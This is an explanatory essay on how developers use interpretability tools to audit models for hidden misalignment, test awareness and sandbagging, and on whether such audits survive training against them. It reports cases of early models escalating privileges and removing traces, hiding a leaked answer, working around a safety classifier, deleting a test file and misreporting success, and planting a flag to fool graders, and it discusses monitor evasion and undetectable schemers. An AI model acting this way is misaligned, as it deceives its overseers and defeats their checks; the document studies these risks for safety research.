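When developers assess a new model, they don't know whether it has a hidden flaw, so they can't check their findings against a known answer as they can when a flaw has been planted. Anthropic has still published a good deal of evidence from the internals of its own models, mostly in system cards, the technical documents that developers publish alongside new models.

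Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has 26 pages on white-box investigations, many of them about whether the model recognised tests. In one test, researchers used a series of emails to try to trick the model into blackmail. According to Transformer's news article about the card, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features that seemed to represent the situation as artificial were active while the model processed the emails. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

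Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising when it was being tested, which its scores alone couldn't have shown. But with the features linked to that recognition suppressed, it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so the researchers hadn't uncovered a secretly malign model.

Readers disagreed about how reassuring this was. In an online discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one participant argued that test awareness couldn't be the main explanation for the good behaviour, because some of the test situations could easily have come up in ordinary use. Another replied that this was weak evidence, since a scheming model would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident. The same objection applies to steering, because a model that no longer suspects a test may still see nothing worth the risk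 of misbehaving in the situation researchers have given it.

### Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains how this kind of steering works. Researchers wrote pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation and another stating that it was talking with a user. They subtracted the activations on the second from those on the first to get a direction for test awareness. They then repeated the model's evaluations while steering against this direction at every layer, with a strength of 0.1 times the average size of the activations in the middle of the model. This was roughly the most they could subtract before the model's output began to break down.

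The researchers tried four such directions, along with controls made from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only the direction from the testing and conversation prompts had much effect. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour, mainly helping with misuse and following harmful instructions in a system prompt. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers subtracted.

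The other three directions were also meant to capture whether a situation was a test or real. If the researchers had tried only those three, they might have concluded that test awareness hardly mattered. When steering changes nothing, the model's behaviour may not depend on test awareness, or the researchers may have used the wrong direction.

The increase in misuse is also ambiguous. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than in tests. Anthropic suggests another possibility, that the model recognises misuse partly by suspecting a test. A request to help build a weapon, for example, looks like a test partly because it is so blatant, and it would look the same coming from a real criminal. If so, steering removed a warning sign that the model would normally have in real use too.

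Anthropic used the same method to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Suppressing the model's test awareness or its tendency to refuse did not significantly change its scores on two sets of biology questions, which is mild evidence that it was not sandbagging on those questions.

The card also gives a good reason to seek evidence from model internals. In one exercise, researchers told models to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its written reasoning 74 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 still completed the task undetected in only 18 per cent of attempts, but its written reasoning was a much less reliable guide to its actions.

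### What Mythos Preview was concealing

Two months later, Anthropic used internal methods much more extensively on Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a verbaliser that put activations into words. The researchers gave most weight to ideas that recurred at several points in a text. They ran these analyses on early versions of the model, which misbehaved more than the final one.

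In one session inside Anthropic, an early version of the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to put code into a configuration file that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment, it gave the innocent explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

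Here the internal evidence pointed to a motive that the model hadn't stated. But there were other signs of trouble. The model had called its own approach "sneaky", and the transcript showed that it had worked around a restriction and then removed the traces.

In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight".

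The model wrote that phrase in its visible reasoning, so a reader could have caught the deception without any internal tools. The features were more informative about the earlier search. None of the worrying ones were active when the model wrote it, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. An investigator could use this to separate an honest mistake from the dishonest decision that followed, although the judgement depends on the autoencoder having the relevant features.

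The two tools sometimes gave different impressions. When a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model agreed with the block but then left a gap in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it did this, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic proposes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That is plausible, but a reader who saw only the features would probably have thought worse of the model.

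Anthropic's ordinary monitoring, in which other models read transcripts, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, and none in the final version. Researchers could hardly have found behaviour this rare by inspecting activations in a few hand-picked conversations. In the two cover-ups, internal analysis mostly helped explain misbehaviour already visible in the transcripts.

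### Finding problems during training

Anthropic also found problems by using internal analysis to monitor training. Researchers identified features matching a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any on which one of these features was more active than on 99 per cent of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those with an uninteresting explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. People then read the most worrying groups.

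By design, each feature flags about one in every hundred transcripts that resemble the comparison set, even if nothing is wrong with them. The method therefore depends heavily on the model that sorts the flagged transcripts, because nobody will read a transcript if that model misclassifies a real problem as fiction.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but lacked a tool for doing so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, and checking the result alone would have given no reason to reject it. But Anthropic points out that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. Internal monitoring was useful here because the possible problem was in what the model was learning, which the output did not show.

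In a few other training episodes, the researchers found signs that the model was thinking about its grader without writing about it. One task prohibited macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. The model used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script, where it had no function. The verbaliser described the line as a signal to possible checkers and a trick to hide what the script did.

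In another episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its changes broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning in writing that removing a file was different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of the points in the transcript, and some of these references included worries about being "penalized for deleting tests".

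The sparse autoencoder showed features for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because its output mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. This is an example of the coverage problem in a real assessment, since researchers relying on the autoencoder alone would have missed the model's apparent concern with its grader.

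However, repetition is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a verbaliser that picked up the context could have repeatedly guessed at a grader. The task's instructions said that most of the reward would come from making the tests pass. The researchers also didn't test whether thoughts about grading affected what the model did. The motive is therefore an inference, although the deleted file and the misleading report are certain.

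### What steering changed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's steering experiments give stronger evidence about causes. Researchers took real sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as caution and perfectionism, had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive-emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, which is consistent with the steering results. Anthropic found the effect of emotions somewhat unexpected, and it would have been hard to guess from transcripts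 alone that a more relaxed model would take more destructive actions.

A second result complicates any plan to use features to detect misbehaviour. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for passwords and other credentials it lacked. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider the search and tried ordinary methods. When they amplified it strongly, the model also searched less, because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more likely, but strong amplification made it less likely.

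According to Anthropic, such a feature represents both the idea of a forbidden action and disapproval of it. The hypothetical monitor in the 2024 safety-case sketch would end a session whenever a high-concern feature activated. On this evidence, it might sometimes stop a model that was about to refuse. A developer could accept those false alarms, but would have to expect them most often in the dangerous situations where a well-behaved model thinks hardest about what could go wrong.

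Internal analysis was less successful at explaining why cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour became more common during the later stages of training. The researchers struggled to link the increase to particular internal representations, partly because the effects of individual features changed during training. They had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands, which suggested that training had directly rewarded very similar behaviour in at least some cases.

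### How often Mythos Preview suspected a test

The most widely quoted figure from the internal analysis is about 29 per cent, the share of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests in which Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. In these tests, another model plays a user or sets up a scenario and looks for misbehaviour. The researchers excluded scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They applied the verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's replies and had a language model judge whether its description referred to an evaluation.

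The result depends a great deal on what the researchers counted.

| What the researchers counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns in behavioural tests | 7.6%, whether written or not, and another 9.4% unclear |
| Separate conversations in behavioural tests | 28.7%, unwritten |
| Whole investigations, which can include several conversations | More than half |
| Single turns in real coding sessions | About 0.3%, all unwritten |

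The 29 per cent is evidently the figure for separate conversations. It is much higher than the figure for single turns because one suspicious turn is enough to count the whole conversation. If each turn independently had a 7.6 per cent chance of showing awareness, the chance of at least one in a conversation of n turns would be

1 − 0.924ⁿ

which is 27 per cent for four turns and 33 per cent for five. Real turns aren't independent, but the two figures are compatible. The figure for whole investigations is probably too high, because some end with a debriefing that openly discusses evaluation.

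Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions showed suspicion of being tested, which suggests that the verbaliser doesn't report such suspicion indiscriminately. But ordinary coding is very different from the dramatic situations in the behavioural tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that false suspicions could be more common in real high-stakes situations.

In one test, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, and its written reasoning cited only the danger of nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser, however, described a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. The model may have refused because of the danger, because it suspected a test, or for both reasons.

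Anthropic also built a simple probe for test awareness, but its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's. The two methods are meant to measure the same thing, so such weak agreement means at least one of them must often be wrong. The researchers were more confident in cases that both flagged, but the published percentages come from the verbaliser alone.

Anthropic argues that 29 per cent is low enough, taken together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the kinds of scenario that aroused the most suspicion and the rest. This is less convincing because the suspected tests also differed from the unsuspected ones in subject. Suspicion was most common in scenarios about shutting the model down, giving it a lot of autonomy when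 the stakes were high, or letting it discover wrongdoing. These are the situations in which developers most need to know how a model behaves.

Steering is a better check because researchers can compare similar scenarios with and without test awareness. They suppressed three directions in an early version of Mythos Preview, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse. Deception scores increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Overall, the steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6.

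Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the card, says the company has no direct evidence that such steering would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only in situations the model thinks are real. Anthropic also didn't use steering in its most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers.

### How much the verdicts rested on this evidence

Anthropic explains in its risk reports how it combines this evidence with other evidence. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Opus 4.6 and rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gives four main reasons for this rating. It didn't expect its training to produce dangerous goals, it found none in its assessment, it thought the model was incapable of hiding them, and it thought the model too limited to do ambitious harm without being noticed. Interpretability is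 one of seven kinds of evidence that the model couldn't hide dangerous goals.

Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation. It compares this to neuroscientists' inability, so far, to rule out that a person is lying. Its interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6. The company thinks they would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a wide variety of situations, but it doesn't think they would have caught misalignment that appears only in situations they didn't study.

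A hypothetical example shows how different these two claims are. Suppose each kind of misalignment has a 10 per cent chance of being present, and the investigation wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned models. If "likely" means that the investigation catches 80 per cent of models with broad misaligned goals, a clean result reduces the chance of such goals to 2.3 per cent. If the investigation catches only 10 per cent of models whose misalignment is confined to rare situations, a clean result reduces the chance of that kind only to 9.5 per cent.

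Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk was higher because the model's greater abilities allow it to do more damage and encourage people to give it more freedom. The company still considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on almost every measure. Even perfect knowledge of the model's goals would therefore have settled only part of the rating.

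In the April update, Anthropic reports finding no signs of dangerous hidden goals. This could mean that there were none, that the model hid them, or that the tests never brought them out. Anthropic thinks the model probably couldn't have hidden them, because the model did badly on tests of keeping secrets and of reasoning without writing anything down. It also thinks any other dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up while its staff were using the model for real work. Internal evidence matters most in answering the worry that the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic relies on two safeguards against this, steering and real use inside the company, and calls real use the primary one.

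The update considers six ways a misaligned model might cause serious harm, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning its successors' training data, and lists the factors that reduce each risk, including monitoring, security, human review and the model's probable lack of inclination to try. The list doesn't name interpretability, though interpretability contributes to the judgement about the model's inclinations. Anthropic describes its white-box work on other recent models as limited and as a source of further reassurance. Without the internal evidence, Anthropic would probably have given Mythos Preview the same rating, but with less confidence that test awareness hadn't distorted the results.

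This is much closer to Nanda's suggestion of using interpretability as one imperfect defence among several than to the "brain scan" that Amodei described. Supporters can still point out that without internal tools, Anthropic couldn't have estimated how often the model suspected a test without saying so, or noticed its apparent concern with graders in training. These findings bear directly on whether developers can trust their behavioural tests.

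Tests of Mythos Preview's behaviour also exposed problems. Andon Labs, an outside company, found that an early version ran a simulated business much more aggressively than earlier models when told to maximise profit. Another outside partner gave an early version the record of an AI research project in which the assistant had already begun to undermine the work. The model continued the sabotage over twice as often as Opus 4.6 did.

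Anthropic says that when it first let staff use early versions widely, it didn't know how reckless they could be. It had seen loosely similar cheating during training, but couldn't tell how this would carry over to real work, and its automated behavioural tests didn't reproduce long sessions on networked computers well enough to show the danger. For this model, the detailed internal analysis served mainly to investigate destructive actions that had already happened, using transcripts of them. It may help Anthropic recognise the next model's problems sooner.

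Outside scrutiny concentrated on Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work rather than on the internal analysis. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitor. The exercise uncovered several new weaknesses, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human-designed strategy. The monitor is a language model that reads transcripts, so testing it doesn't show whether the verbaliser's descriptions or the features' labels are accurate. Those judgements still depend mostly on Anthropic's own researchers, who also chose which cases to publish.

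The weakest part of the April argument may be its reliance on the model's inability to keep secrets. Mythos Preview was the first Claude model that sometimes completed a covert side task undetected while writing out long reasoning. A technical error had also allowed the written reasoning to affect the model's reward in 8 per cent of training episodes, which made that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Anthropic still considered the model's ability to act covertly low, and was moderately confident that it couldn't have concealed broad misaligned goals throughout the assessment. If a later model is good at keeping secrets, this argument will fail, and the company will need much stronger evidence from the model's internals or elsewhere.

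## Whether internal audits hold up when something works against them

Wrong labels and missing features cause errors in an audit even when nobody is trying to influence its result. An audit is adversarially robust if it stays accurate when something pushes it towards a clean result.

Three things can work against an internal audit. A developer may retrain a model repeatedly until it passes. A training process may use measurements of the model's internals as a training signal, for example by penalising the model whenever a probe for deception gives a high score. Or a model may know how its developers examine it and try not to get caught. The first two can make an audit unreliable even if nobody, including the model, intends to deceive anyone.

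### Retraining until the audit passes

Suppose an audit finds a flaw, and the developer retrains the model and audits it again. Each retraining removes the flaw 5 per cent of the time, hides it from the audit 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. The developer carries on until the audit finds nothing. The chance that this process ends with the flaw removed is

0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.85² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3

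so two thirds of the models that finally pass still have the flaw. Only the ratio of 5 to 10 matters. The 85 per cent of retrainings that do nothing just make the process longer, and a pass after one retraining is as doubtful as a pass after twenty.

This can happen with a fairly good audit. In an earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models were misaligned and the audit missed 10 of them. Leaving false alarms aside, a developer who discarded the 90 it caught would keep 910 models, of which 1.1 per cent were misaligned. If the developer instead retrained those 90 until they passed, 60 of them would still be misaligned, bringing the total to 70 out of 1,000. That is only 3 percentage points lower than before the audit, even though the audit still catches nine in ten misaligned models that it hasn't seen before.

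The 5 and 10 per cent figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which presumably depend on what the developer changes. A developer who trains the model to behave well in the exact situations the audit used seems more likely to hide a flaw than one who corrects the faulty reward that caused it.

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) argues for discarding models that fail a misalignment test. In his example, 90 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and the test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned. If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, and misaligned models need only a small change to pass,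 MacDermott thinks the aligned share will probably stay at about 10 per cent.

Discarding models is expensive, though. With MacDermott's numbers, only 18 per cent of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, uses the example of runs that cost 10 billion dollars each, which would make the average total about 56 billion. The reply expresses doubt that a company would discard more than a few models.

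Another point in the reply is that successive attempts share the same people, data and methods, so each failure is evidence that the whole approach is poor. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work and that none do. The chance of alignment is still 50 per cent after a pass on the first run, but only about 38 per cent after four failures and a pass on the fifth.

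### Training on the internal readout

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument against training a model on an interpretability tool's output. He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds an unaligned thought, the model can avoid the penalty by having fewer such thoughts or by having them in a form the detector doesn't recognise. Training rewards both changes, because the detector gives them the same score.

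This is hard to dispute as an account of what training rewards. But Yudkowsky says only that training selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for hidden ones, without establishing how much it selects for each. If hiding a thought takes a much bigger change to the model than dropping it, training could select mostly for aligned thoughts.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* turns this into a simple probabilistic model. Training might produce an aligned model, a schemer that a monitor can detect, or a schemer that it can't, where a schemer is a misaligned model that hides its misalignment. In the paper's example, these outcomes have probabilities of roughly 30, 60 and 10 per cent. The result of training against the monitor depends on what replaces the detectable schemers.

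| Effect of training against the monitor | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Removes detectable schemers and favours neither of the others | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Removes them and triples the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Turns every detectable schemer into an undetectable one | 30% | 0% | 70% |

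The post's rule is that training shouldn't make an undetectable schemer more likely. To satisfy it, training must multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least

1 + P(detectable schemer) / P(aligned)

which is 3 here. The post's author sees little evidence that training would be that effective and would abstain. The formula also has a surprising consequence, which is that the more often the monitor catches something, the more dangerous it is to train against it.

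The last row of the table, which isn't in the post, applies MacDermott's assumption that a caught model is only a small change away from an uncaught one. The second row gives the same mix as discarding every detectable schemer and starting afresh, so someone who expects that result has little reason to fear training on readouts in particular. Most of the disagreement about such training is over which row is most accurate. Researchers have defeated some internal monitors in experiments, so the bad outcomes aren't merely theoretical, but the experiments don't establish how common those outcomes would be in the training of a large commercial model.

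Some people think the danger justifies an outright ban. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model produced it or on any technique for analysing that process.

In 2025 Nanda listed the possibility that a smart model might learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't read it, but he thought this might be harder than faking outputs. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow behaviour as a stand-in but forbid internals. Internals might be better for some purposes, such as rewarding a model for doing the right thing for the right reason and not because it knew someone was watching.

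He expects the result to depend on what else the model could learn, because training tends to take the easiest route to a better score. The detector has to be very robust if evading it is the only way to do well on a task, but a weaker one may be enough to tip the model towards an acceptable approach that is nearly as easy. He worries more about methods that keep updating the detector during training, because these might produce models whose internals are hard to read with any similar tool. He guesses that after training against a fixed probe, researchers could probably build a new one that works. He presents these views as intuitions that experiments should check.

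Nanda was partly answering criticism of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Intentional Design*, Goodfire describes developing technology to steer models during training. Nanda thought large developers were unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their training systems would be a "massive pain". One commenter replied that using a probe's output as a reward would take at most a few days to implement. If so, only the developers' own restraint keeps them from doing it.

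### Keeping interpretability as an independent test

Defenders of interpretability most often accept Yudkowsky's argument and adopt Amodei's rule of treating interpretability like a test set. The rule works well against the danger of training on a readout, and it works even better if developers respond to a failed audit with something other than another attempt to pass.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that a developer might get a better model by using the test in training. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form

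odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on the test may push the last fraction down to 1, so that passing is no evidence of alignment, but it may also make the model more likely to be aligned. In MacDermott's example, half of the models left after discarding failures are aligned. If training on the test instead raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better, even if the test became useless. This is a fair point about how to produce aligned models, but it doesn't help with verification, because the developer could no longer use the test to find out whether the share had risen to 60 per cent or stayed at 10.

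Nanda questions whether there is yet a test worth protecting. Early in 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards was experimental and had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's interpretability work on Mythos Preview a few months later was more extensive, but the company's verdict still didn't depend heavily on the model's internals. Even so, a developer gives up little by following the rule now, and would find it hard to restore a model's readability after training it away.

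Anthropic assessed its own compliance in the April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview. It calls the danger "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The company says it doesn't train directly against its alignment audits or monitors. When one of them finds a problem, researchers look for the cause, build a simple separate test that reproduces the problem, and try fixes on that test. They take the training data for the fix from a third set of situations, so the audit can still serve as an independent check.

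Anthropic describes a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Researchers traced this to an imbalance between training datasets that made the model react to certain features of style, and they corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety requests. Addressing blackmail by models took several months and used data very unlike the test that had revealed it. The company deliberately left some issues alone, such as models' tendency to report wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hadn't studied the causes well enough to fix them in a principled way.

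In the retraining example, this procedure should make a fix more likely to remove a flaw and less likely to hide it. If each retraining removed the flaw 10 per cent of the time and hid it 5 per cent of the time, one third of the passing models would still have it instead of two thirds. Anthropic doesn't estimate these chances, and doing so would be hard because the audit can't distinguish a hidden flaw from a removed one. Researchers also still use the audit's findings to decide which problems to work on, so some information leaks from the test into training, as Amodei warned. Anthropic rates the overall risk of Goodharting for Mythos Preview as low. That seems reasonable for its internal tools, but outsiders mostly have to trust the company's assessment.

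The rule against training on monitors had two exceptions, both involving written reasoning rather than activations. First, Anthropic had filtered some training data from earlier models using those models' chains of thought. Second, the technical error exposed reasoning to the reward, but only in office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

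Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) counts at least two independent incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning. Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught such errors fairly reliably. It acknowledges that Anthropic's safety argument didn't rely much on written reasoning, and it doesn't consider the incidents typical of the company's safety work. Redwood is mainly concerned that a developer can wrongly believe it has kept a test independent of training.

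OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's evidence that the harm was small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood considers these findings moderately strong evidence against serious damage.

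Developers are probably less likely to train on activations by accident than on written reasoning. Because written reasoning is text, a simple bug can pass it to a grader, whereas someone has to write code to feed a probe's score into a reward. That protection would disappear if developers adopted training on internals for other purposes.

### Using several tools

A developer could also use some tools in training and keep others back for auditing. Suppose the retraining example has left one fixed model for every two with a hidden flaw. If a second tool, not used in the retraining, catches half of the hidden flaws, then half of the models that pass both audits are sound. If it catches 90 per cent, 83 per cent are sound. But if retraining hid the flaws from both tools, the second adds nothing.

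The benefit therefore depends on whether the tools fail in different ways. Probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalisers all read the same activations, so a change that makes a concept harder for one to find may affect the others too. The verbaliser applied to Mythos Preview reported thoughts about a grader that the autoencoder didn't show, which is some evidence that the tools have different blind spots. The weak agreement between the verbaliser and the probe for test awareness is less encouraging, because two noisy tools can disagree without either being a good check on the other.

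*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 survey of the arguments, tentatively concludes that developers should be more open to using such signals in training if they choose carefully which to train on and which to reserve for evaluation. It cites a few results suggesting that training may be safe when the signals are strong and diverse enough. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* proposes checking this by training against some monitors and seeing how the rest perform. It concedes that success in this test wouldn't guarantee the same result in unmeasured situations. One commenter argued that researchers don't yet have enough independent monitors to run the test properly.

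### Models that know how developers examine them

The claim that internals are harder to disguise than outputs is most plausible when the model itself is working against the audit. A model has no obvious way to control its activations as it controls its words. Anthropic's J-space experiments also suggest that a model could become worse at planning if it hid its thoughts completely. However, the model only has to hide them from the tools its developers use, and much of the research on those tools is public and may be in its training data.

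Anthropic's evidence about Mythos Preview gives some reassurance. If the model doesn't write about a topic, Anthropic expects that it can reason about it only as far as a single run through its layers allows, which limits how elaborate an unwritten plan can be. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't storing useful information in the exact wording. In one set of covert tasks, it avoided detection in about 3.8 per cent of the attempts with long written reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

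These tests measure the model's control over its text, which is at best indirect evidence about its control over its activations. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming, since it could probably tell it was being tested. But the tests may also have been unrealistically hard, because the instructions stated the secret, which made it easier to let slip.

A model may also pass an internal audit without disguising anything. If it recognises that it is being evaluated and has no reason to plan anything harmful at that point, its activations may contain no harmful plan. Yudkowsky describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system doesn't seriously consider turning on its creators until it fully expects to succeed. Before then, developers could read all its thoughts correctly and still find nothing, because it wouldn't yet have considered doing so. To catch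 such a model, they would have to recognise the disposition that leads to the plan, or keep reading the model's internals while it is in use.

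## Whether the methods can be ready in time

Interpretability methods could become accurate and hard to fool, but too late for the models that people most need to check. This objection has three premises: reliable methods need several more years of work, models that need them will arrive sooner, and developers won't hold those models back until the methods are ready. If all three are true, people will depend on some models before anyone can verify them.

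The first two premises come from a 2025 essay in which Amodei bet on an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning by 2030 to 2035, and thought that systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. These dates are three to nine years apart, but "as soon as" gives an early possibility, not a best guess. Someone could accept both statements and still expect the MRI in 2031 and such systems in 2032. The essay therefore supports a gap as a serious possibility, not a prediction. Amodei treated the gap as a serious possibility too, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

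Amodei's timeline for AI progress has since stayed the same or shortened. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, he said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted by Glenn Lockwood, that AI might be only one or two years from the point where one generation builds the next on its own. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He doesn't appear to have published a new date for the MRI.

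The second premise doesn't depend on a country of geniuses, though. Developers need internal methods as soon as their other checks stop working, and there are signs that those checks have started to fail. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview couldn't have hidden dangerous goals rested partly on that model's weakness at unwritten reasoning, so the argument is weaker for Mythos 5.2. This isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 is hiding anything, and Anthropic can still learn from its staff's use of the model.

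### The 2027 goal

Meeting Anthropic's goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 would not necessarily resolve the timing problem, even though that date falls years before the "MRI" is expected. The goal is a target that one company set for itself, while the 5 to 10 years is Amodei's forecast for the field. The goal is also less demanding, since Anthropic could meet it with a tool that finds most flaws in the models of 2027 and still lack one that developers could depend on for much more advanced models. Anthropic could also miss the goal without giving Amodei any reason to withdraw his forecast.

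Without a published test, nobody outside Anthropic can say with much confidence whether the company has met the goal. A simple count of problems would be a poor test, because the few that an audit misses may include deception. Nobody knows the total number of problems in a real model either, because researchers can't count the ones they haven't found.

When researchers plant the flaws themselves, they at least know how many there are to find. In AuditBench, the set of 56 flawed models, an automated auditor with white-box tools succeeded in an average of 46.9 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model, just short of "most" if that means more than half. But the auditor could also chat with the target model, so the figure doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed. A better auditor might pass the same test with the same white-box tools. "Reliably" is also ambiguous, since it could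 mean that an audit catches a given flaw nearly every time or that at least one of several attempts usually does. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have withdrawn the goal or announced how it will judge whether the goal has been met. In the most relevant statement, an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand models' mechanisms. Over the past year, according to Lindsey, the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This could produce a useful detector sooner, since catching some of a model's problems doesn't require understanding it fully. But the team is also putting less of its effort into the complete understanding that would best support a claim that nothing is wrong.

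### A goal with a date

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of non-binding targets that accompanies its scaling policy, contained a more specific goal. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed or changed targets, gives the full wording. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a target date of 1 October for "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution describes the character and principles that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Part of the goal was to assess models' alignment systematically, with interpretability providing "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic also planned to red-team its arguments thoroughly, probably by running the assessment on model organisms designed to defeat it.

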